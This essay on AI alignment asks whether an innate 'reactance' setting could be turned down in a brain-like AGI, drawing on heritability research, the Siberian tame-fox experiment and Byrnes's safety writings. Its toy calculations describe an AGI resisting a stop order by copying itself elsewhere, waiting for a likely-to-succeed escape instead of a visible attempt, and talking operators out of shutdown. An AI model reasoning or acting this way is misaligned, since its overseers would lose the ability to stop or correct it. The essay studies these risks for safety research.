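The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller has argued that heritable differences reveal something about what is innate. In his 2022 essay *The heritability of human values*, he criticizes shard theory, which the AI researchers Quintin Pope and Alex Turner developed. According to shard theory, the genome supplies fairly crude reward circuitry, and human values grow out of it through learning.

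Miller objects that even abstract political and religious values are heritable, while growing up in the same family often has little effect on them. He adds that the heritability of many traits rises with age. He would expect it to fall if genes only set up a few simple rewards before birth and learning did the rest.

Byrnes finds the rise with age unsurprising. He imagines a girl, Alice, whose innate reward function would make her sympathetic to authoritarian ideas. As a sheltered child, she can't adopt them because she has never heard them. By adulthood she has met more people and read more, so she is much more likely to have come across the ideas and liked them. Byrnes admits he doesn't know what kind of reward function would have this effect.

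Byrnes's reply gives the argument about AGI some support, because it allows innate differences in reward to produce heritable differences in attitudes. But it also means that a heritable attitude need not be an innate setting itself. Byrnes likes a certain brand of chocolate, the Charles River, his neighbour and thousands of other things, and he doesn't think there is a gene for each. He guesses that it would take thousands of lines of code to describe the innate reward circuitry, and millions or billions to describe everything an adult wants. Reactance could be part of that innate circuitry, or it could be one of the many wants that develop from it.

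Pope replied that shard theory doesn't predict any particular heritability, and that his rough guess is that values are about 50% heritable. The theory is mainly about how genes can influence values. He and Turner argue that the genome can't easily attach a reward or a penalty to an abstract idea such as death, because each brain learns the idea for itself and stores it in different neurons.

Being told what to do is also an abstract idea. To resent the email about the template, an employee has to understand language, managers and whose job it is to decide on layouts. If Pope and Turner are right, genes can't simply specify an aversion to being told what to do. They could more easily specify an aversion to something physical, and babies do protest when someone holds their arms still. Learning might then extend that aversion to instructions like the email. In that case, the innate setting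 would govern the reaction to physical restraint, and what the person learned would determine how far it spread.

Miller thinks Pope and Turner conclude that genes can't do something because they can't imagine how genes would do it. Nobody fully understands how genes build a hand either. He points out that jumping spiders have extra eyes that detect predators behind them, so evolution can build protection against death into an animal without giving it a concept of death. This is a fair reply to the claim that an innate dislike of control is impossible, but it doesn't show that people differ because they have different amounts of that innate dislike.

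A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum version of *The heritability of human values* objected that heritability can't support the conclusions Miller draws from it. Miller asked what measure of genetic influence would be better, and the commenter didn't have one ready. The objection is still sound, because the lack of a better measure doesn't make heritability suitable. An identical twin who shares Alice's politics could have come to them through her reward function, her temper or the way people treat her.

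Another commenter gave what may be the most plausible account of innate settings. AI learning systems have many settings that programmers choose before training, such as the strength of the system's curiosity relative to its other rewards. The brain probably has many too, and they probably differ between people. These would be fully innate parameters, but changing one would affect far more than reactance. For example, lowering an AI system's curiosity to make it less defiant might mainly make it learn less.

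### Tame foxes

The best evidence that genetic changes can reduce resistance comes from foxes. In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding farmed silver foxes in Siberia for tameness alone. Lyudmila Trut, who worked with him and later took over the experiment, described the results in a 1999 article, *Early Canid Domestication*.

The experiment began with 30 male and 100 female foxes. From when each pup was one month old, an experimenter regularly offered it food while trying to stroke it. The researchers didn't train the foxes, and they let only the tamest breed, usually under 5% of the males and about 20% of the females. The tamest group, which they called the elite, whimpered for attention and licked people's hands. Elite foxes made up 18% of pups in the tenth generation, 35% in the twentieth and 70% to 80% by the late 1990s.

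Upbringing doesn't explain the difference between the tame and aggressive foxes. The researchers gave newborn pups to foster mothers and moved embryos between tame and aggressive mothers. Trut concluded that genes accounted for about 35% of the variation in how defensively foxes reacted to people. This is similar to the heritability of many human personality traits, yet it was enough to transform the population.

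By the breeder's equation, a trait's average changes each generation by the additive heritability multiplied by how far the chosen parents are above the old average. The best 5% of males average about 2.06 standard deviations above the mean and the best 20% of females about 1.40, so the parents average about 1.73. If all of the 35% heritability is additive, each generation should be 1.73 × 0.35, or about 0.6 standard deviations, tamer than the last. After ten generations, the total would be about six standard deviations, if the genetic variation doesn't run out. Selection can therefore move a trait far beyond the range of the original animals, so the limited range among living humans doesn't show how low a trait could go.

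Other traits changed alongside tameness. Some foxes developed floppy ears, white patches and curly tails. Pups began to show fear at about nine weeks instead of six, and after a dozen generations the foxes had little more than half the usual level of stress hormones in their blood. Belyaev suspected that selecting for tameness altered a few systems that regulate development throughout the body. If so, tameness might depend on something like a master setting, and the ears and patches would be side effects of changing it.

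In *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome* (2020), Kathryn Lord and colleagues accept that selection made the Siberian foxes tamer, but doubt that it produced the other traits attributed to it. The foxes descended from animals on fur farms in eastern Canada, where people had been breeding foxes since the late nineteenth century and had already selected some for tameness. Some foxes there had white patches long before Belyaev started his experiment. Such traits can also become more common by chance in a small breeding population.

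Without the ears and patches, there is much less reason to think one setting lies behind everything. The genetic evidence also suggests many influences. In 2018, Anna Kukekova and colleagues compared the genomes of tame, aggressive and ordinary farmed foxes and found 103 regions that stood out. Some of these will have changed by chance, but nothing in the comparison looked like a single switch.

The foxes are also an imperfect model of reactance, because the test measured how they reacted to an approaching hand. It never required them to do something they didn't want to do or give up something they wanted. A fox that has lost its fear of people and licks the experimenter's fingers may still refuse to get into its cage.

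Belyaev bred from whichever foxes behaved best, so he could succeed without knowing which underlying traits he was changing. The programmers of a brain-like AGI would need to know more if they wanted to write a low setting into it directly. The candidates from the fox experiment include less fear, a later start to fear and a weaker stress response, but no one measured whether the foxes disliked being controlled.

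## Whether designers of a brain-like AGI could set it low

The fourth premise of the argument about AGI is that designers could find the innate parameter behind reactance and set it low, and the fifth is that a low setting would make the system accept control. Steven Byrnes has described in some detail what the code for an AGI's drives might look like, so we can test both premises against his model of the brain.

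### Learning and steering

In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems*, Byrnes divides the brain into two parts. The learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, makes up over 90% of the brain's volume. Its early outputs are random, and it becomes useful only through experience. The steering subsystem consists mainly of the hypothalamus and the brainstem. Genes lay out its circuits in advance, and it supplies the innate rewards and punishments that shape what the rest of the brain learns to do.

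On this account, a squirrel's cortex and a human's learn in roughly the same way, but the squirrel's brainstem rewards the animal for burying nuts in autumn. AI researchers rely on the same principle when they use one learning algorithm for chess and Go and change only the reward and the data. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* calls the model a "remarkable synthesis" of the research, though the model is still a hypothesis.

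The programmers of a brain-like AGI would write the steering part themselves. Byrnes thinks a few drives, such as curiosity, are probably necessary for a system to become intelligent. Other human drives, including hunger, fear of spiders and the social instincts, are optional. His evidence that social instincts are optional comes from people he calls high-functioning sociopaths, who seem to lack many of them but can still do science and carry out elaborate plans. Programmers could also invent drives that no animal has, such as a reward whenever a company's bank balance goes up.

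If reactance is a drive, it is almost certainly optional, and designers could set it to zero by not building it in. Byrnes expects developers to leave out most human drives because an AGI doesn't need them and nobody knows how the brain produces them. Few people are trying to find out, and he complains in *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025) that almost nobody working between neuroscience and AI studies the reward function itself.

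He also thinks that an AGI built this way would be dangerous. For example, rewarding it for a rising bank balance would work well while the system was fairly stupid. A cleverer system would discover that it could borrow money or hack into the bank's website, and would later realize that its programmers might stop it. It would then have a reason to escape their control, even though nobody had given it a desire for freedom.

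Designers would have to work at keeping reactance low only if they deliberately copied human social instincts, because they might copy reactance too. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (Byrnes, 2026) proposes copying two of these instincts. Sympathy Reward makes it pleasant to think that a friend is happy. Approval Reward makes it pleasant to think that a friend feels good about you, and it develops into pride and respect for social norms.

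He believes the same circuits work in reverse for enemies, so that people enjoy an enemy's suffering and want to pick fights with that enemy. To remove this, he suggests keeping the quantity that marks someone as a friend or an enemy always positive. This is the kind of edit the fourth premise requires.

Even this edit might have side effects. Byrnes suspects that people recognize a feeling in someone else by briefly and involuntarily feeling it themselves. An AGI that could never feel spite might therefore misread spiteful people. He considers keeping spite at a very low level, or including it only during training.

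### The symbol grounding problem

To copy an instinct or leave it out, designers need to know what it responds to. Some instincts respond to simple things. For example, a young mouse that has never seen a bird will run from a dark shape growing larger overhead, because its brainstem has its own crude visual system, which can detect an expanding dark blob from birth. The mouse's genes can't connect the running to the neurons in its visual cortex that represent birds, because it hasn't yet learned to recognise birds and nobody could predict which neurons will end up representing them.

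Insults are a harder case. In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 13. Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, Byrnes imagines that an acquaintance, Rita, makes a remark about politics that implies he is stupid. He thinks the remark hurts because of an innate drive to be liked and admired. But he had to learn who Rita is, what politics is and how a remark can imply something, so his genes somehow have to connect the drive to a pattern of brain activity that didn't exist when he was born. This is the symbol grounding problem, and Pope and Turner's doubts about innate attitudes to death are based on the same difficulty.

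Evolution seems to have produced ways around it. Goslings learn to follow whatever roughly mother-like object they see between 13 and 16 hours after hatching, even a boot. Byrnes suggests that a crude innate detector picks out the object and trains a dedicated circuit to recognise it, and that the training then stops permanently. Small children's fear of strangers could work similarly. An innate circuit might detect that an adult is close and produce fear unless the child has learned to expect comfort from that person.

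Byrnes thinks most social instincts solve the symbol grounding problem by responding to a faint version of other people's feelings. Someone who watches a stranger get punched in the stomach winces slightly, because the thought overlaps with the thought of being punched. The wince reaches the steering subsystem along a fixed route, so innate circuits can respond to it without any concept of strangers or punches. Byrnes admits that a critic could instead take the symbol grounding problem as a reason to reject his whole model.

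Byrnes told one commenter that status is too abstract to be an innate goal, even though people obviously want it. In his view, no set of genes could pick out "high status" in a brain that has to learn what status is, but genes could make it rewarding to sense that someone is thinking of you with pleasure. That simpler reward would lead people to seek status, claim credit, avoid blame and follow norms. Byrnes would be more pleased to hear that Tom Hanks secretly admires him than that an obscure official does, even if the official could help his career more.

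### Whether autonomy is an innate goal

Byrnes doesn't say whether autonomy is also too abstract to be an innate goal, so any definite answer has to be inferred from his model. A footnote to his *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* lists other social drives that he thinks have their own circuits, including play, loneliness, love, lust and a drive to feel feared. Autonomy isn't on the list, but he doesn't claim the list is complete. He also says designers would probably want to leave out teenage rebellion, without suggesting how it works in the brain.

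Autonomy seems to have the same problem as status, because people have to learn what an order is before they can resent one. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, Byrnes also argues that our everyday idea of agency depends on a mistaken intuition that a person's choices have no earlier cause. He describes this intuition as partly specific to mainstream Western culture. Genes could hardly attach a reward directly to an idea that some cultures understand differently.

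Reactance might still grow out of simpler innate drives, as status-seeking does in his account. Pride is one candidate. A boy whose favourite singers all ignore the rules may come to like thinking of himself as someone who ignores them too. Hostility is another, since a person who sees her manager as an enemy might enjoy defying him. A third is ordinary frustration when something blocks a goal, whether or not another person is responsible.

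Designers would have trouble turning down some of these possible sources of reactance. Byrnes wants to keep what produces pride because he hopes it will make an AGI honest. Any system with goals will have some reason to avoid obstacles. Only hostility looks easy to remove, and Byrnes would remove it anyway. If reactance comes from a mixture like this, the reward function would have no autonomy term for a designer to turn down.

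Byrnes listed several signs that a behaviour comes from an innate drive, and reactance shows some of them. One sign is that people keep doing it even when it does them no good. The women at Duke who moved away from their own opinions had nothing to gain by it. However, resisting bossy people often does help, so the women could have learned a general habit and applied it where it was useless.

Another sign is that the behaviour appears before the animal could have learned it. Babies protest when someone holds their arms, but they are reacting to restraint, not to orders. Byrnes also looks for an involuntary expression or a brain region that produces the behaviour when stimulated. Nobody seems to have found either for reactance as distinct from anger. Heritability is also a sign, though a trait can be heritable for many other reasons. Together these signs make some innate contribution likely,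 but they don't point to a separate desire for autonomy.

Jacob Cannell has a very different theory. In *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (2022), he argues that many apparently separate drives, even fun, come from one general drive for empowerment, roughly the ability to influence what happens next and keep one's options open. On his account, a baby learns to control its limbs because they affect what it can do, and later tries to influence its parents because what they think determines what it is allowed to do.

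Byrnes objects that a newborn can't know which skills will empower it. Baby bats flap their arms constantly and baby humans don't, although flapping is equally useless to both at that age. He takes this as evidence of separate innate drives for particular movements. Cannell replies that a system that only tried to maximise its options would flap its arms if it had a bat's body.

Cannell's theory would make the desire for control innate, which helps the argument about AGI, but also much broader than that argument requires. If the same drive leads a child to learn to walk and to argue about bedtime, a designer who weakened it to stop the arguing might get a system that never learned to do much. The argument is strongest if the desire for autonomy is innate but separate from everything else, and neither theory supports that.

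Byrnes shares the hope behind the argument. He believes people's personalities differ because their innate drives differ in strength, and he plans to use personality research to identify these drives. He wants to use the results to make an AGI that cares about the truth and respects other people's preferences. He says the detailed understanding this would require doesn't exist yet.

### An order to stop

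Suppose designers did find an autonomy term and could set it to any value. Some invented numbers illustrate how much they would gain by setting it to zero.

An AGI is halfway through designing a solar cell when its operator orders it to stop. If it obeys, it loses 50 units of future reward. Resisting would certainly succeed but would reduce its reward by 5 units, perhaps because it has to copy itself to another computer. A reactance term adds 20 units for defying the order. Resisting therefore yields 50 − 5 + 20 = 65 units more reward than obeying.

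With the reactance term at zero, resisting still scores 45 units higher than obeying (50 − 5). The AGI no longer minds being given orders, but it resists this one because it wants to finish the solar cell. Similarly, Helen, the patient, was happy to let someone else plan her meals but still rang the clinic about the salty soup.

Byrnes makes a similar point about spite. He thinks sympathy for the victims and some planning would be enough for an AGI without spite to stand up to bullies. In the same way, an AGI without reactance could find enough reason to stand up to its operators.

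The example is much simplified. A brain-like AGI would act on learned desires rather than by adding up rewards, and those desires might be only loosely related to its reward function. It might have learned to value being the kind of system that stops when asked, so the example shows only that removing reactance doesn't guarantee obedience.

It also assumes that the AGI would lose a lot by obeying. Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, challenges the idea that power is useful for so many goals that advanced AI systems will tend to seek it. If he is right, many systems might have little reason to resist being stopped. That suggests some would obey because they had little to lose, which doesn't make the reactance setting any more important.

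### What would make the system obey

With the reactance term at zero, the AGI obeys if it would lose more than it would gain by resisting. In the table, one number changes at a time. A positive figure means resisting is better than obeying.

| Situation | With reactance (20) | Without reactance |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 65 | 45 |
| Stopping forfeits only 3 units | 18 | −2 |
| Resisting costs 60 units | 10 | −10 |
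| Obeying earns a bonus of 48 units | 17 | −3 |
| Resistance works only 5% of the time | 17.5 | −2.5 |

In each of the last four rows, removing reactance changes what the AGI does, but only because something else already makes resistance unattractive. A low setting would therefore be most useful for minor orders. If an office system barely cared about a report's layout, removing its reactance might be enough to make it use the new template.

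Designers could try to reduce what the AGI loses by stopping. Suppose the 50 units would arrive at one unit a day. A system that cared only about the next four days would lose 4 units by obeying and 5 by resisting, so it would obey. But it would also have little interest in a project that took a month. Byrnes describes the same trade-off for an AGI that advises people on the dangers of AI. If it cares too much about the future, it will escape and act on its own, and if it cares too little, it won't concentrate on what matters. He thinks a level in between could work, partly because some humans seem to have it.

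Rewarding the AGI for obeying creates a different problem. Resisting leaves it with 45 units, so the bonus must be more than 45. But if the bonus is more than 50, the AGI does better when told to stop than when left alone, so it has a reason to misbehave until somebody orders it to stop. The designers have to set the bonus between 45 and 50, and they would have to adjust it constantly because the value of carrying on depends on how its work on the solar cell is going.

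Good security makes resistance less likely to succeed. If the AGI loses the same 5 units when an attempt fails, and loses its future reward anyway, then without the reactance term resistance is worthwhile only when the chance of success is above 10%. A further penalty of 20 units for failing raises this threshold to about 36%. However, a more capable AGI would be more likely to succeed, so security that contained one version might not contain the next.

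With the reactance term's extra 20 units for defiance and no penalty for failing, the AGI would resist even if it had no chance of succeeding, but without those units it would wait for a good opportunity. Turning reactance down could therefore remove the hopeless, visible attempts that would have warned its operators and leave the attempts most likely to work. Byrnes has the same worry about a ruthless AGI that is afraid of getting caught, which he expects would wait until it had a really good plan.

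One reader of his notes suggested making AGIs risk-averse, an idea the reader credited to William MacAskill and Elliott Thornley. Suppose an AGI can cooperate and get 16 units for certain, or rebel and have a 50% chance of getting 50 units and otherwise get nothing. Rebelling is worth 25 units on average. But if the AGI values each outcome at the square root of its units, cooperating is worth 4 and rebelling only about 3.5, so it cooperates.

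Byrnes replied that such an AGI would also take the safe payment for bad advice that sounded good. If people asked it how to prevent someone else's rogue AI from destroying everything, it could please them now with a plan that wouldn't work, and nobody would be left to complain when the plan failed. The reader disagreed, arguing that a risk-averse AI would prefer an almost certain reduction in the danger to a gamble on removing it completely. They disagreed mostly about whether people would accept honest advice, and no amount of risk aversion in the AI would guarantee that.

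### Aiming at deference directly

Designers could try to add a desire to accept control instead of removing a dislike of it. Researchers call an AI system corrigible if it lets people correct it or switch it off, and some use the word for a system that wants to help them do so.

Byrnes mentions that programmers might invent a drive to do whatever the human supervisor wants, but he says nobody knows how to implement it. The supervisor's wishes are an abstract idea that the AGI has to learn, so programmers also face the symbol grounding problem.

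But designers, unlike genes, can look inside the system after it has started learning. They might find the part of the network that represents a stop order and attach a reward to obeying it. Byrnes considers a method like this for connecting an AGI's social instincts to its ideas about human emotions. If such a method worked, designers could give an AGI an attitude to being controlled even if humans have no innate attitude of that kind.

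But he sees a dilemma in this. If the programmers keep updating the AGI's reactions, new technology will eventually create situations in which their signals no longer reward what the programmers intended. If they stop updating them, the AGI's understanding of the world will keep changing until its old reactions no longer mean what they used to. For example, an AGI might learn to obey orders to stop working, and later split its work among a thousand copies of itself. It's not obvious what an order to one copy should mean for the rest.

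A deferential AGI would also need to leave people free to decide what orders to give it. Byrnes points out that an AGI can avoid a shutdown by disabling the button or by talking its operator out of pressing it. A useful adviser has to be able to change people's minds, so designers can't simply forbid persuasion. They would need to distinguish good advice from manipulation, and Byrnes hasn't found a definition that does this reliably.

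Max Harms, for example, proposed in 2024 that an AI should be penalised for changing people's values from what they would have been if it had done nothing. Harms accepts that this would also discourage harmless conversations about philosophy and offers it only as a stopgap. Byrnes thinks the problem is worse, because even a true fact can change what somebody wants. If an AGI tells its operator that the solar cell contains a poisonous metal, she will probably, and rightly, change her mind about the project.

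*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* offers a more optimistic view. According to the essay, the motives that matter most for safety are those that lead an AI to reject rogue actions, and these needn't closely resemble human ones. An AGI could refuse to disable the stop button without calculating what it would gain, much as an honest person refuses to steal. In the toy case, this would remove resistance as an option, so the 45 units wouldn't matter.

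This seems the best reply to the toy case, and Byrnes accepts part of it. He thinks an AGI can care about the future without becoming ruthless if it also cares about how it acts in the present. But he worries that its long-term goals could slowly override this concern. An AGI that wanted a certain future and respected social norms might gradually change the norms until they allowed what it wanted. He leaves open whether an AGI with enough foresight would notice this and stop itself.

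He also prefers human-like motives where possible, because people have long experience of how human motives go wrong. But a refusal to take rogue actions can be tested whatever motives produce it. The most important tests, though, would involve situations in which the AGI really could take over, and nobody can safely arrange those.

### What a low setting would cost

An AGI that readily accepted control would accept it from bad people as well as good ones. In Burger's obedience experiment, a desire for control may have helped some people refuse to go on giving shocks.

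Designers might avoid this by giving the AGI other reasons to refuse. It could care about the man receiving the shocks, or have a firm rule against hurting people. But the more reasons to refuse they add, the more often the AGI will disobey, and its operators won't always agree that the reasons are good. Letting the AGI judge orders for itself makes its safety depend on its own judgement instead of on the person giving the orders.

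A low setting might also make the AGI's advice worse. Byrnes's favourite plan, which he says he hates and expects to fail, is to build a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd", an AGI that would think about how to protect the world from dangerous AI and tell people its conclusions whether or not they wanted to hear them. He expects that an AGI seeking people's immediate approval would flatter them, and that one seeking their eventual approval would brainwash them. Even an AGI that prided itself on being helpful would tend to flatter, because most people don't find it helpful to be told repeatedly that they are wrong.

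This doesn't show that the AGI needs reactance. Byrnes traces his own love of argument to a dislike of being confused, and he says annoying people hardly bothers him when he is sure he is right. Someone like that might follow an order to use the new template without complaint and then explain at length why it is bad.

Trait reactance correlates with low agreeableness, so a designer who copied the temperament of people who like being told what to do might unintentionally copy their readiness to give way in an argument. But the correlation is only moderate, so many people could argue readily and still do as they're told. A designer would have to copy the causes of truthfulness and obedience separately, and nobody yet knows what those causes are.

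The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza argue that if an AI deserves the same moral consideration as a human, it is wrong to design it to be a cheerful servant that doesn't appreciate its own worth. Its cheerfulness doesn't justify the design, because the people who benefit from its service made it cheerful. Schwitzgebel and Garza think such an AI should also have room to question the values it was given and perhaps reject them.

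The objection applies only if a brain-like AGI would have experiences or interests of its own. Byrnes thinks it would probably be conscious even if its designers tried to prevent this. On that view, designers can't avoid the ethical question by promising to build an unconscious tool.

One reply is that nobody chooses their own starting desires. Humans got theirs from evolution, and parents try hard to raise reasonably cooperative children. The comparison is imperfect, because parents don't usually aim to raise children who will work for them forever, and they have much less influence over their children than a programmer would have over an AGI.

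A better reply is that low reactance isn't servility. Helen can let somebody else plan her meals and still think her life matters as much as anyone's. The violinist who plays exactly as her conductor asks doesn't lack self-respect either. An AGI with no special dislike of orders could still have its own projects and a clear sense of its own value, and refuse to do anything degrading. The ethical objection is much stronger when an AGI is designed specifically to be deferential, because it is then meant to want what its operators want.

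The toy case makes the position more uncomfortable, because an AGI with reactance set to zero could still want to finish its solar cell. It would then have good reasons to resist and might be locked in by its operators' security, so it would not be a willing servant. To avoid that, designers would have to change what it cares about, which is what Schwitzgebel and Garza object to.

Someone who took both the danger and the ethical objection seriously might want an AGI to defer to people only until they had good evidence that its values were decent. Humans treat children roughly this way. But a child's impatience with the arrangement helps end it, and an AGI that didn't mind being controlled might never ask for more freedom.
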